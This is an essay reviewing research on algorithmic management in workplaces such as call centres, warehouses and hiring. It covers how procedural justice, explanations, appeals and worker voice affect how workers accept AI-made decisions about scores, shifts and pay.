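# Procedural justice and worker voice in workplace AI deployment

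## Algorithmic management, procedural justice and worker voice

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do all or part of a manager's work: drawing up rosters, assigning tasks, monitoring and rating people, setting their pay, hiring and dismissing them. Procedural justice is the perceived fairness of how someone makes a decision, not of the decision itself. Worker voice is a chance for workers, individually or through representatives, to give the decision-maker their views, whether or not those views change anything. Together, these subjects raise the question of whether workers accept an automated system more readily when their employer explains its decisions, hears appeals against them or consults staff before buying it. Whether workers or the firm end up better off is a separate question, because workers could accept a system more readily without either benefiting.

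Lee and colleagues coined the phrase "algorithmic management" in 2015 to describe ride-hailing platforms, which direct drivers without the usual employer and supervisor. In *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue*, Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk (2025) trace its later spread into ordinary workplaces, where the software more often assists a human manager than replaces one. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) defines it as any software, with or without AI, that fully or partly automates a manager's tasks. This includes both a roster program that follows fixed if-then rules and a program that learns from past data who is likely to perform badly. Whether the software uses AI matters in law, because the European Union's AI Act covers only tools that qualify as AI.

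### A call centre as an example

Vendors already sell the components of a system that would score every call in a call centre and use the scores to set shifts and bonuses. Christl (2023), in *Surveillance and Algorithmic Control in the Call Center*, examined several thousand pages of documentation for software from Genesys, a large American supplier, and also looked at some of its competitors. The Genesys system can transcribe recorded calls and search them for listed words, adding points for words such as "perfect" and "thank you" and subtracting points for words such as "unacceptable" and "ridiculous". It scores the customer and the agent (the worker who takes the call) separately, then adds the two scores. In one sample report, a customer score of −30 and an agent score of +27 give the conversation a score of −3.

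An employer can then set the scheduling module to let higher-performing agents choose the better shifts and holiday dates. NICE, another vendor, sells a system that ties bonuses to measures such as average call length, punctuality against the schedule and customer satisfaction, and shows each agent what they could earn on a dashboard. Equitable Growth (2026), an American research centre, describes AI assistants that listen to calls, track their tone and suggest what the agent should say next.

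The example is a composite. Christl worked mainly from vendors' documents, and nobody knows how many employers switch these features on. The software alone also doesn't determine what a score means to the person who gets it, since a −3 can start a coaching session in one firm and a disciplinary file in another. For *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace*, Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026) interviewed 34 call-centre workers in Britain and Greece, who attributed their worries about the new tools to managers, company culture and the business model at least as much as to the technology.

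### How common the tools are

In 2024 the OECD surveyed 6,047 mid-level managers at firms with 20 or more employees in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan and the United States. The survey covered fifteen uses of software, including allocating schedules, tracking the tone of calls and rewarding good performance. *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces*, the OECD's policy brief on the survey, reports that 90% of American managers said their firm had at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. More than three-quarters of the American managers reported ten or more of the fifteen.

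The OECD attributes these very high adoption rates partly to its broad definition, which counts a firm as an adopter even if it only uses software to record working time. Tools that evaluate people are rarer outside the United States, at 35% of firms in the European countries and 11% in Japan. Across all six countries, firms more often use software to reward good performance (23%) than to punish bad performance (14%).

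Workers report lower figures. The newest come from *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) by Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, which is based on interviews held in 2024. Of the EU employees in the sample, 19% reported that software tracks their performance, 18% that it assigns their tasks, and 10% that it sets their working hours. Clerical workers were among the most exposed. For *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025) surveyed 70,316 people by telephone in all 27 member states in late 2024 and early 2025, and 24% of workers said that automatic systems allocate their working time. Wording probably explains part of the gap between 10% and 24%, because Eurofound let respondents choose among four degrees of extent, while the telephone survey asked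 for a yes or no.

Surveys of employers disagree even more widely. A study for the European Commission, reported by Euronews (2025), found that a quarter of Europe's workplaces used algorithms or AI for decisions that managers traditionally make. In a 2024 EU survey of more than 41,000 establishments, reviewed by Riso and colleagues, only 9% allocated tasks or shifts automatically. That survey covered many more small workplaces than the OECD's and asked about far fewer tools. Equitable Growth (2024) found that more than two-thirds of nearly 1,300 US workers reported automated surveillance or monitoring, and fewer reported automated management of tasks and schedules. A fair reading for Europe is that software sets the hours of between a tenth and a quarter of workers. All of this fieldwork was done by spring 2025, so the share may well be higher now.

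In the OECD survey, 60% of managers said the software improves their decisions, yet nearly two-thirds of those who use it reported at least one problem. The most common was unclear accountability when a decision turns out wrong (28%), followed by difficulty understanding the software's logic and poor protection of workers' health (27% each). Difficulty understanding the logic matters for procedural justice because a team leader who cannot work out why the system gave an agent a low score can neither explain the score nor judge a complaint about it.

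Managers at almost two-thirds of the firms in the survey said their firm had consulted workers or their representatives about the tools. Workers' accounts may differ. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describes a survey of 168 call-centre workers by a South Korean union federation's research institute, in which 1.5% reported any consultation between management and labour over the introduction of AI. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the South Korean sample is small, the institute has an interest in the result, and some respondents worked at centres without AI. But they are a reason to check who answered when a survey reports that consultation took place.

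### What makes a procedure fair

Psychologists distinguish four kinds of perceived fairness at work that people often combine when they complain. *Justice at the Millennium* (Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues, 2001), which pooled 183 studies, sets out the distinctions. Distributive justice is the perceived fairness of an outcome. In the theory J. Stacy Adams published in 1965, people compare their own ratio of rewards to contributions with somebody else's. A customer service agent who spends all day on furious customers and earns a smaller bonus than a colleague on the easy queue has a distributive complaint. Procedural justice concerns how the employer arrived at the bonus. Informational justice is the perceived adequacy and honesty of the reasons given, and it suffers if the team leader can only say that the system produced the number. Interpersonal justice is the respect and politeness with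 which managers treat people.

All of these are perceptions. In this literature an act counts as just when most people see it as just, so a high rating for procedural justice doesn't prove that the scores are right. But in 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal set out criteria that tie the perception to features of a procedure that an outsider can check. They apply to the call centre as follows.

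- *Consistency.* The procedure should work the same way across people and over time. Software applies one word list to every agent, which looks ideal. But agents on the cancellations line hear "unacceptable" all day, and if the employer uses the combined score, the same rule penalises them for their queue. Ratings can also steer which calls an agent receives, and those calls then shape the next rating.
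- *Lack of bias.* Whoever decides should have no stake in a particular result. An employer who saves money whenever agents miss the bonus threshold has a stake in where the threshold lies. Prejudice can enter through the software as well: speech recognition may cope badly with some regional dialects, as Christl notes. Managers themselves disagree about the net effect. American managers in the OECD survey commonly believed that the tools reduce bias, while Europeans and Japanese were more likely to see no change or an increase.
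- *Accuracy.* The decision should rest on correct information. A customer who is angry about a bill may give a poor rating after a perfectly good call, and the software can file that rating under the agent's name.
- *Correctability.* Some mechanism should exist to put wrong decisions right. Here that means a person who will listen to the recording, change the score and restore the shift choice, preferably before the roster has run.
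- *Representation.* The procedure should take account of the views of the groups it affects. Agents know which phrases calm a caller and which merely sound polite, and the employer could ask them before fixing the list.
- *Ethicality.* The procedure should fit prevailing moral standards. Genesys points out to customers that supervisors can listen to a call without the agent's knowledge, and many people would object to that even if every resulting score were accurate.

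Automation is almost inherently consistent, at least in a narrow sense. The other five criteria for procedural justice depend on choices the employer makes around the software.

Judgements of outcome and procedure are easier to define than to measure separately. Colquitt, in *Organizational Justice* (2012), puts the usual correlation between ratings of the two at between 0.5 and 0.6. Agents who have just lost a bonus, for example, are likely to think poorly of the scoring method too. Still, the two judgements predict different things. In 1989 Robert Folger and Mary Konovsky asked employees of a manufacturing plant about their latest pay rise. Ratings of the procedure better predicted commitment to the firm and trust in the supervisor, while ratings of the outcome better predicted satisfaction with pay. A fair process might therefore earn an employer some loyalty without making employees more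 satisfied with their pay.

### Voice, decision power and the four procedures

The idea of voice comes from research on legal disputes. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, who introduced procedural justice to psychology in 1975, distinguished control over the process (presenting one's arguments, with enough time to do so) from control over the decision. Disputants in their studies were willing to let a third party decide as long as they kept control of their own case. People accept an outcome more readily, even a bad one, when the procedure seems fair, which later researchers named the fair process effect.

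A call-centre manager could hold three meetings about a scoring system, record every objection and switch the system on unchanged. The agents would have had voice but not decision power, which is the ability to change, delay or block the system. On Thibaut and Walker's evidence, some of them might accept it anyway. Acceptance therefore needs to be kept separate from outcomes. Acceptance covers what workers think of a system or do about it, including whether they approve of it, trust it, comply with it or stay in the job. Outcomes are what happens to workers and firms, such as pay, job security, workload, health, errors and productivity. An agent can trust a scoring system that keeps misrecognising her accent, and agents can still resent a system after their union has bargained away its worst effects.

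Employers and lawmakers mostly rely on four procedures to give workers some influence over such systems, and these differ in how much power they transfer. An explanation gives the agent reasons for a score or a shift but, by itself, no say in either. An appeal lets the agent contest a decision afterwards, one case at a time, and its force depends on whether the person who hears it can and will overrule the software. Direct participation involves workers earlier, when the firm is choosing the word list, testing the scores or deciding whether to link them to pay, though management usually keeps the final word. Representation works through a union or a works council, a body that employees elect and that has legal rights to information, consultation or, on some matters, consent. Workers hold decision power in the full sense when the council's consent is required or when a union has written limits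 into a binding contract.

### What the evidence can show

Researchers have tested these procedures in different ways, and much of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing different kinds of studies. In a vignette experiment, people read a short invented scenario, such as one in which software denies an employee a promotion, and rate how fair it seems. The experimenter randomly assigns versions with or without an explanation, so any difference in the ratings comes from the explanation. But because participants have no job at stake and won't be living with the system six months later, these experiments can provide evidence about initial acceptance but little about outcomes.

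Margalit and Raviv ran a field experiment in 2024 with 1,500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. According to a summary by Riso and colleagues, workers who received positive feedback from an algorithm put in less effort and produced poorer work than workers who received identical feedback from a human manager. This is firm evidence about behaviour because the experiment used random assignment and observed real work, though online piecework lacks the colleagues, careers and unions of a call centre.

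Survey correlations cover whole labour markets but do not establish the direction of causation. Eurofound finds that employees whose performance is monitored by software report worse health and well-being, and that the association is stronger for monitoring than for automated task allocation or scheduling. Monitoring may wear people down, and firms may also install it where the work is already punishing. Results also depend on how workers are categorised. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found no significant harm to working conditions among workers who face both digital monitoring of their activity and automated evaluation, many of whom work in finance and insurance.

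Matched administrative data link official records on individuals, such as wages and periods of employment, to facts about their employers, such as whether the workplace has a works council. Researchers can follow the same people for years and compare similar firms, which makes these data the best source on pay and job security. However, the data don't show what anyone thought of the procedure, and firms with a works council may differ from firms without one in unrecorded ways.

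Case studies can trace how a procedure works, who used it and where it broke down, which the records do not show. Nilsson and colleagues (2024) studied two Swedish logistics companies where warehouse workers used to get picking lists from managers and now take detailed instructions from handheld devices. Most found the change constraining and stressful, but the researchers observed that participation and support from the company could ease the strain. A study of two firms cannot establish how often the same thing would happen elsewhere.

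## Why a fair procedure makes people accept a decision

Psychologists broadly agree that the fair process effect exists, but they have argued for decades about its cause. The cause matters to an employer that wants staff to accept a scoring system. If people value a hearing because it can change the result, a hearing that never changes anything should lose its effect once they notice. But if they value it as a sign that the firm takes them seriously, even a hearing with little influence may work, as long as they think the firm is sincere.

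Procedure matters most to people who have just received bad news. Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld documented this in a 1996 review, and Colquitt and colleagues call it perhaps the most robust finding in the literature on justice at work. For example, an agent who missed her bonus is more likely to ask how the firm calculated it than one who got it. Any explanation of the fair process effect therefore has to account for people who got a bad outcome.

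### Control over the result

On the instrumental account, which goes back to Thibaut and Walker, people care about procedure because it gives them some control over what they get. This would explain why the disputants in their studies insisted on presenting their own case, which was their remaining means of influencing the verdict. Similarly, a call-centre agent whose score fell after a caller lost his temper over a bill would want to explain this to her team leader because the team leader might then correct the score. If nobody could change the score, she would have little reason to value the conversation.

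Long-term self-interest can also explain why a worker accepts a decision that goes against her. Over many decisions, a fair procedure will probably treat her better than an unfair one, so she can still prefer it when she loses.

### Standing in the group

E. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler's relational account (1988) holds that people draw part of their self-worth from the groups they belong to, and judge their standing in a group by how its authorities treat them. Huo, Smith and colleagues (1996) list three things people look for from an authority: motives they can trust, unbiased consideration of the facts, and the dignity and respect due to a full member.

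An agent can find all of this in an appeal she loses. The team leader may have listened to the recording, talked to her as a colleague and still concluded that the score was right. According to Smith et al. (1998), people look for information about themselves in how an authority treats them, which is why that treatment affects attitudes far removed from the decision, including commitment to the organisation, views about the legitimacy of institutions and willingness to help the group.

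The two accounts make different predictions about people who speak too late to change the decision. If only control matters, these people should find the procedure no fairer than people who never speak do, except perhaps where they hope to influence the next decision. If standing matters, they should still find it fairer, provided that the listener seems to care. Comparing early and late voice is much less useful for telling the accounts apart, because both predict that early voice will seem fairer. Early voice gives people more control, and asking them beforehand is also more respectful than asking them afterwards.

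### Voice that comes too late

Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley ran the best-known test and published it in 1990 as *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*. An experimenter set students a target for a work task. Some students gave their opinion before the experimenter settled the target, some gave it only afterwards, and some had no say. The students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, followed by those who spoke afterwards and then those who had no say.

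The gap between late voice and no voice supports the relational account, because students who spoke after the decision had no control over it. The gap between early and late voice fits either account, for the reason given above. The experiment therefore shows that control cannot be the whole explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from control and how much from respect. It was also a single session with students, who had no reason to doubt the experimenter's sincerity. A worker whose firm has already ignored her views on three systems may react differently to a fourth consultation. Researchers have found that people can be more resentful when their views are visibly ignored than when they are never asked (the frustration effect).

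A later pair of studies varied how much influence people expected to have. In *Self Appraisal 'Voice' and Perceptions of Justice* (2003), participants appraised their own written assignment after researchers had randomly promised them one of three levels of influence over the final evaluation. Participants who appreciated the chance to express themselves also tended to think the evaluation was fairer. However, the researchers randomised only the promised influence and measured appreciation by questionnaire, so some participants may have enjoyed the self-appraisal because they already thought the evaluation was fair.

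The two motives are also hard to separate in practice, because respect from people in power usually brings practical benefits. In *The Role of Resource and Relational Concerns for Procedural Justice*, researchers asked Salvadorans to evaluate their national government and a procedure for seeking redress after a rights violation. Trust, neutrality and standing affected perceived fairness partly through what people expected to receive and partly through the relationship itself. An agent who trusts her team leader's motives feels respected, but she can also expect better shifts. The link many studies find between trust and perceived fairness is therefore weak evidence that people value respect for its own sake.

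The relational account also has limits. Platow, Brewer and Eggins observe in *Authorities' knowledge of shared group membership and its effects* that the theory mainly concerns authorities who belong to the same group as the person speaking. If people think the authority doesn't know they share a group, they learn nothing about their standing in it from being invited to speak. Many call-centre agents work for a contractor that serves a larger company. If that company's head office asks for their comments on a new scoring tool without seeming to regard them as colleagues, they may see the invitation as a much weaker sign of respect than a similar one from their own manager.

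Cropanzano et al. (2001) add a moral account to these two, in which people care about justice because they think fair treatment is right, whether or not they gain from it. They propose a framework of multiple needs that includes all three motives. This also seems to me the most reasonable reading of the experiments, since none of them rules out any of the motives.

### How closely fairness goes with attitudes and performance

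Experiments such as Lind, Kanfer and Earley's show that voice raises ratings of fairness. Employers also want to know whether those ratings go with other outcomes, such as commitment and good work. The broadest evidence comes from two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many separate studies. The 2001 review by Colquitt and colleagues covers research published from 1975 to 1999, and *Justice at the Millennium, a Decade Later* (Colquitt, Scott and colleagues, 2013) pools 493 independent samples. The table gives average correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

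| | Procedural justice, 2001 | Process control alone, 2001 | Procedural justice, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 0.51 | 0.30 | – |
| Commitment to the organisation | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Trust | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.56 in the supervisor, 0.54 in the organisation |
| Job performance | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common. In the 2001 review, perceived procedural justice and commitment had a correlation of 0.48, so differences in perceived procedural justice statistically account for about 23% (0.48 × 0.48) of the differences in commitment between employees. The other 77% reflects other factors, including measurement error. For performance, the same calculation gives 9% in 2001 and under 4% in 2013. Employees who see procedures as fair therefore tend to have noticeably more positive attitudes but only slightly better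 performance.

Even the figures for attitudes probably overstate the link. In many of the studies, the same employees rated both the firm's fairness and their own satisfaction, and people in a good mood tend to rate both highly. Commitment may also lead employees to judge their employer as fairer, so cause may run the other way. The link also varies a lot around the average. After correcting for unreliable measurement, the 2013 review put the middle 80% of correlations between procedural justice and performance between −0.01 and 0.49, so in some workplaces there may be no relationship.

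The middle column of the table is the relevant one for an employer thinking about voice, because "procedural justice" in the other columns often comes from questionnaires that mix voice with consistency, accuracy, politeness and good explanations. Process control by itself is more weakly linked to every attitude in the table, and its link with performance is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

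The 2001 review also tested how much each element adds to perceived procedural fairness after accounting for how fair people think the outcome is. Leventhal's criteria, such as consistency and accuracy, kept a substantial effect (a standardised coefficient of 0.30), as did respectful treatment (0.26). Process control added almost nothing (0.03). This comparison somewhat understates the effect of voice, because one of Leventhal's criteria is representation, which covers much of the same ground. Still, it suggests that a firm gains little from giving workers a hearing if its scoring is inconsistent and its managers are disrespectful.

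Researchers commonly explain the link between procedural justice and performance by reciprocity, meaning that employees repay fair treatment with effort. The 2013 review tested this with a statistical model that linked procedural justice to trust, commitment, a sense of support and a good relationship with the supervisor, and linked these to performance. Employees who rated procedural justice one standard deviation higher performed about 0.12 standard deviations better by this route, a modest difference. Reciprocity explained almost nothing about theft, sabotage and similar behaviour, which employees' emotions explained better. Because the data are correlational, the sequence in the model is plausible but unproven.

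### A test with AI hiring systems

The two accounts also differ on how much a decision-maker's error rate should affect people's desire for an appeal. If people want an appeal because it corrects errors, they should want it more from a system that errs often, but the error rate should matter much less if they want it because it shows respect. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) tested this in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* with 1,919 US job seekers recruited through the online research platform Prolific. About three-quarters said an AI system had evaluated them before.

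The study was a conjoint experiment, a method in which people choose between invented options that differ in several ways at once. Each respondent made eight choices. Every time, the screen showed two hiring systems side by side, and the respondent picked the one they would prefer to be evaluated by. A computer set six features of each system at random:

- *Who decides.* The AI decides alone, the AI screens applicants before a human decides among those who pass, or the AI makes suggestions and a human decides.
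- *Errors.* The system wrongly rejects about 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants.
- *Explanation.* The applicant gets a meaningful explanation or none.
- *Opt-out.* The applicant can or cannot ask for a human evaluation from the start.
- *Appeal.* A human will or will not review a rejection.
- *Bias audit.* The system does or does not have an independent audit for bias.

Because the features varied independently, the researchers could isolate the effect of each one. They measured the average marginal component effect, which is the change in the probability that respondents choose a system when one feature changes, averaged over all combinations of the other features. Respondents chose 57.9% of the systems that offered an appeal and 42.3% of those that did not, so the effect of an appeal is 15.6 percentage points. This figure averages over people who care a great deal about an appeal and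 people who hardly care, so it doesn't show what share of applicants want one.

| Change to the system | Effect on the probability of choice |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +0.287 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +0.285 |
| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +0.257 |
| Appeal to a human after rejection | +0.156 |
| Opt-out to a human from the start | +0.129 |
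| Meaningful explanation | +0.128 |
| Independent bias audit | +0.068 |

Applicants valued having a human in charge of the decision about as much as preventing the wrongful rejection of 20 in every 100 qualified candidates. They valued the chance to appeal a little over half as much, and the bias audit least, perhaps because it gives an individual applicant nothing to use after a rejection.

To separate the two accounts, Wang and colleagues then compared the effect of an appeal at different error rates. They used an equivalence test, which requires positive evidence that any difference is small. An ordinary significance test can fail to find a difference either because none exists or because the data are too noisy to reveal it. Before examining the data, they decided to treat a change of less than 0.05 in either direction as negligible. They then ran one test to rule out a rise of 0.05 or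 more and another to rule out a fall of 0.05 or more. Both succeed when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.05 and +0.05.

The effect of an appeal changed by 0.001 between error rates of 10% and 30%, with an interval from −0.020 to +0.022, well within the test's limit of 0.05. That limit is fairly generous, at almost a third of the appeal's whole effect, but the result also held with a stricter limit of 0.03. If applicants had valued an appeal strictly in proportion to the number of mistakes it could reverse, its effect would have tripled, from roughly 0.08 at the lowest error rate to 0.23 at the highest. The actual effect at the lowest error rate was 0.150.

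The effects of the opt-out, the explanation and the bias audit also stayed steady within the 0.05 limit, but the effect of human involvement did not. Its advantage over AI alone was 0.285 and 0.289 at the two lower error rates, then fell to 0.239 when the AI wrongly rejected 30%. If applicants valued human involvement for correcting errors, the advantage should have grown. The fall was not significant under an alternative statistical model, however, so it is weak evidence. Comparing the two kinds of human involvement is more informative. Applicants slightly preferred a human who receives the AI's suggestions to one who sees only the candidates the AI has passed. Only the first can rescue someone the AI would have rejected, yet the preference did not grow with the error rate.

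These results count against a simple version of the instrumental account, in which the value of an appeal depends on the errors it corrects. They are weaker evidence for the relational account. Wang and colleagues point out that applicants may doubt whether an appeal would work in a system that errs often, or may take the existence of an appeal as a sign that the true error rate is lower than stated. People comparing two columns of six features may also simply add up the good ones, and so give an appeal the same weight at every error rate, whatever their reason for wanting it. A 2022 study by Nussberger and colleagues partly conflicts with these results. People valued being able to interpret AI decisions at every level of accuracy, but rated this as less important when accuracy was higher.

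The choices were also hypothetical, with no job depending on the answer, and respondents could not reject both systems. The descriptions presented every feature as if it had no drawbacks, although a real appeal takes time and effort. They also gave no information on how well the appeals worked, so a respondent could imagine a careful reviewer, while a real employer might appoint someone who approves whatever the software proposes.

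Applicants differ from employees in ways that could push the results in either direction. An applicant can go to another employer and has no standing in the firm yet, so on the relational account an employee of ten years should care more about respectful treatment. But that employee has probably also seen colleagues appeal and knows whether any succeeded, so a right to appeal may matter less to them if none did.

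Finally, the researchers asked about AI hiring in general. On a five-point scale, respondents averaged 2.85 on whether an employer that uses AI in hiring has the right to decide this way, and 3.24 on whether they would apply to such an employer. Nearly 8% doubted the employer's right but intended to apply. A firm that measured acceptance by counting applications would count these people as accepting its system.

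## How workers react when software makes the decision

The job seekers in Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt's experiment strongly preferred hiring systems in which a human makes the final decision, but they were choosing between descriptions on a screen. Workers who actually get their tasks, ratings or pay from software often react more mildly, and some consider it fairer than a person. Their reactions are the baseline for judging any procedure an employer might add, because an explanation or a right of appeal can repair a loss of perceived fairness only if the switch to software caused one.

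### Reactions to imagined decisions

Lee (2018), in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, ran an early online experiment in which participants read about a managerial decision made by either an algorithm or a manager. They rated how fair the decision was, how much they trusted it and how it made them feel. For assigning and scheduling work, which people see as mechanical tasks, participants rated the algorithm's and the manager's decisions similarly. For hiring and performance evaluation, which people think need human skills, they rated the algorithm's decisions as less fair and less trustworthy than the manager's.

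In 2020 Newman, Fast and Harmon proposed an explanation called algorithmic reductionism, in which people believe that software reduces them to the things it can count and ignores circumstances a manager would notice. Suppose a call-centre agent spends twenty minutes with a confused and frightened customer. She may expect her team leader to allow for that but the software to record only a slow call. She will then think a rating from the software is less fair than the same rating from her team leader, even if the software is unbiased. In Leventhal's terms, she accepts that the software is consistent but doubts that it is accurate. *AI and jobs* (2025), a research review, adds that people feel they have lower status under an algorithm because its use suggests that their work is simple, a reason closer to the relational account.

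How much power the software has also matters. Pan, Froese and Xue (2025), in *The Role of AI in Performance Appraisal*, gave invented appraisal scenarios to 1,002 employees of large American firms in three experiments. Employees were less satisfied when the AI had more power over the rating, but the size of the effect varied (standardised coefficients of −0.10 and −0.34 in two of the experiments). In the third, giving employees more power over their own appraisal raised satisfaction by 0.35, partly because they felt the procedure was fairer. Employers that use AI in appraisals might therefore offset some of the dissatisfaction by giving employees real influence over the result, if people react to actual appraisals as they do to imagined ones.

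People who have never had an AI manager mostly dislike the idea. *Toward human-centered AI management* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2024) reports a survey of 488 people in the UK, 66% of whom disapproved of replacing human managers with AI. Only about a third disapproved of AI assistants or co-workers. Acceptance was lower among people who thought an AI manager would leave them no channel for appeal (a correlation of −0.43) or would disrespect them (−0.40). It was only weakly correlated with how competent they thought the AI would be (0.15).

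### Reactions to real work and real pay

Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan then hired 504 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to complete a 100-item personality test. Workers knew that either an algorithm or a researcher would judge whether they had taken the test seriously, and that a $1.30 bonus depended on it. The next day, 363 of them came back for the verdict, which the researchers had deliberately made wrong for half of them. Serious workers who lost the bonus thought this was equally unfair whether the verdict came from the algorithm or the researcher. The researchers also found no significant difference in performance, motivation or willingness to do a similar task again. The dislike in their survey did not appear in the experiment, although the job was short and anonymous, and little money was at stake.

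The best evidence in favour of software comes from a warehouse of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. In *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022) randomly divided workers who pick orders from the shelves into two groups for 15 days. One group scanned a barcode to get each list of items and believed that an algorithm had assigned it. The other group got their lists from a person, who in fact assigned them by the same rule.

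Workers in the algorithm group rated the process as fairer by 0.94 to 1.02 standard deviations, which means the average worker in that group gave a higher rating than about 84% of the other group. They also worked 15.6% to 17.9% more efficiently, and the effects lasted beyond the first day. A second experiment with different warehouse workers gave similar results. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap*, the gains were largest among workers who were most sensitive to fairness, which supports the idea that perceived fairness caused them.

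The main experiment had only 50 workers, however, and its human comparison was somewhat artificial. Before the experiment, workers took a printed list from a pile on a table. The researchers compared the algorithm with a person who could have given friends the easy lists, rather than with the warehouse's old routine.

An algorithm that changes who does what can lower productivity. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) studied 95 legal analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, some of whom got their cases from a manager and others from an algorithm. Analysts in the manager group finished about 40% of cases on time, and the algorithm lowered this by about 5 percentage points. Managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts. The algorithm broke that link but spread the work more evenly. Ferreira and Cermeño León suggest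 that even workloads may seem fairer to staff, so a system could seem fairer to them while the agency gets less done.

### An AI manager that paid less

In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) let AI systems set real pay. They recruited 382 players as workers in the video game Minecraft. Each worker had ten minutes to make an iron pickaxe, which can be done in several ways, while a manager watched. After each attempt, the manager rated the worker as a beginner (no bonus), intermediate (20 cents) or advanced (50 cents). Workers had already rated themselves on the same scale. Each worker made three attempts.

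The researchers randomly assigned workers to one of four kinds of manager. One was a skilled fellow player, and another was a human who saw an AI's recommendation before deciding. The third was a rule-based AI that judged workers by how quickly they moved through the steps of the task. The fourth was a decision-tree AI the researchers trained on crowdworkers' assessments of gameplay videos.

After each attempt, workers answered questions about their enjoyment, effort, sense of pressure and freedom of choice, which together measured motivation. After seeing their rating, they answered six questions about the fairness of the procedure and the result. The last two columns of the table show estimated differences from the human manager, with asterisks marking those that are statistically significant.

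| Manager | Ratings of "advanced" | Average bonus per round | Perceived fairness | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46% | 29 cents | – | – |
| Human with AI recommendation | 31% | 26 cents | −0.31 | −0.04 |
| Rule-based AI | 1% | 18 cents | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Decision-tree AI | 1% | 11 cents | −0.41* | −0.14* |

Workers under the rule-based AI earned about 40% less in bonuses than workers under a human, but on average they felt just as fairly treated. Under a human manager, workers felt much more fairly treated when the rating matched or beat their own assessment than when it fell short. This difference was less than half as large under the rule-based AI. Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues think people see less disrespect in a low rating from an impersonal system. Consistent with this, workers were again sensitive to low ratings when a human delivered them after seeing the AI's recommendation.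 However, perceived fairness and motivation both fell under the decision-tree AI, perhaps because it paid even less or because it judged people differently.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. The 40% cut came to 11 cents a round, or 33 cents over the session, and workers also received a fixed fee of $7.80. Workers didn't learn what another manager would have paid, so they couldn't compare their pay with other people's, which in Adams's theory is how people judge whether an outcome is fair. The finding on motivation is also less certain than it sounds. The 95% confidence interval for the rule-based AI runs from a fall of 0.20 to a rise of 0.05, which includes the fall of 0.14 under the decision-tree AI, so the rule-based AI may have reduced motivation too.

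It is also unclear whether the AI or the human managers were right. Bonuses based on the workers' own ratings would have averaged about 28 cents, almost exactly what the human managers paid. But people can overrate themselves, and the human managers earned a flat 50 cents a round however much they awarded. The workers were mostly young men. They could not talk to their manager or to one another, so the experiment shows how people react to an AI manager when they have no voice, individually or together.

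### Control, trust and help for colleagues

Fairness ratings can miss effects on behaviour. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025), in *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*, paired 244 participants who worked on a simple computer task with partners who profited from their work. In some rounds, the workers earned nothing unless they reached a minimum score. Either the partner or an algorithm acting on the partner's behalf decided whether to impose this minimum.

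Workers said that control by a human lowered their motivation (3.39 on a five-point scale, against 4.01 without control), while control by an algorithm made almost no difference (3.81 against 3.83). Yet they performed better when a human imposed a minimum than when a human left them free, while a minimum imposed by an algorithm had no effect. The performance result is fragile, because it did not appear in the first round, which the researchers had planned to analyse first, and workers facing a minimum performed equally well whether a human or an algorithm had imposed it.

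Afterwards, each worker could send the partner some points, and the partner received triple the amount and could return some. Workers who had faced control were less likely to send anything, whether the partner or the algorithm had made the decision. Employers therefore can't assume that leaving an unpopular decision to software will protect their relationship with staff.

Algorithmic management can also harm relations between colleagues. *The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (Granulo and colleagues, TUM School of Management, 2024) describes an experiment in which about 1,000 gig workers wrote advertising slogans for a German van-rental company. An algorithm guided and evaluated half of them, and a person did the same for the rest. The slogans were about equally good, but the workers under the algorithm later offered roughly 20% less advice to their peers, and the advice was worse.

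Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, told 208 online workers that either ChatGPT or a graduate student would grade their image captions. Workers who expected ChatGPT wrote longer captions in less time, but their captions were worse than others of the same length. They also seemed almost twice as likely to use outside tools, based mainly on how often they pasted in text. An employer might still choose the AI, because grading all the captions cost $11.67 with ChatGPT and $6,480 with human graders.

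### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from the type of decision. The warehouse workers welcomed software for assigning tasks, a job Lee's participants already saw as mechanical. Evaluation is more sensitive. In a separate scenario study, Granulo and colleagues found that using algorithms to evaluate performance reduced people's willingness to help others, but using them to plan work did not. *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) reports a field experiment in which AI feedback raised employees' productivity because it was better feedback, but telling employees it came from an AI lowered productivity.

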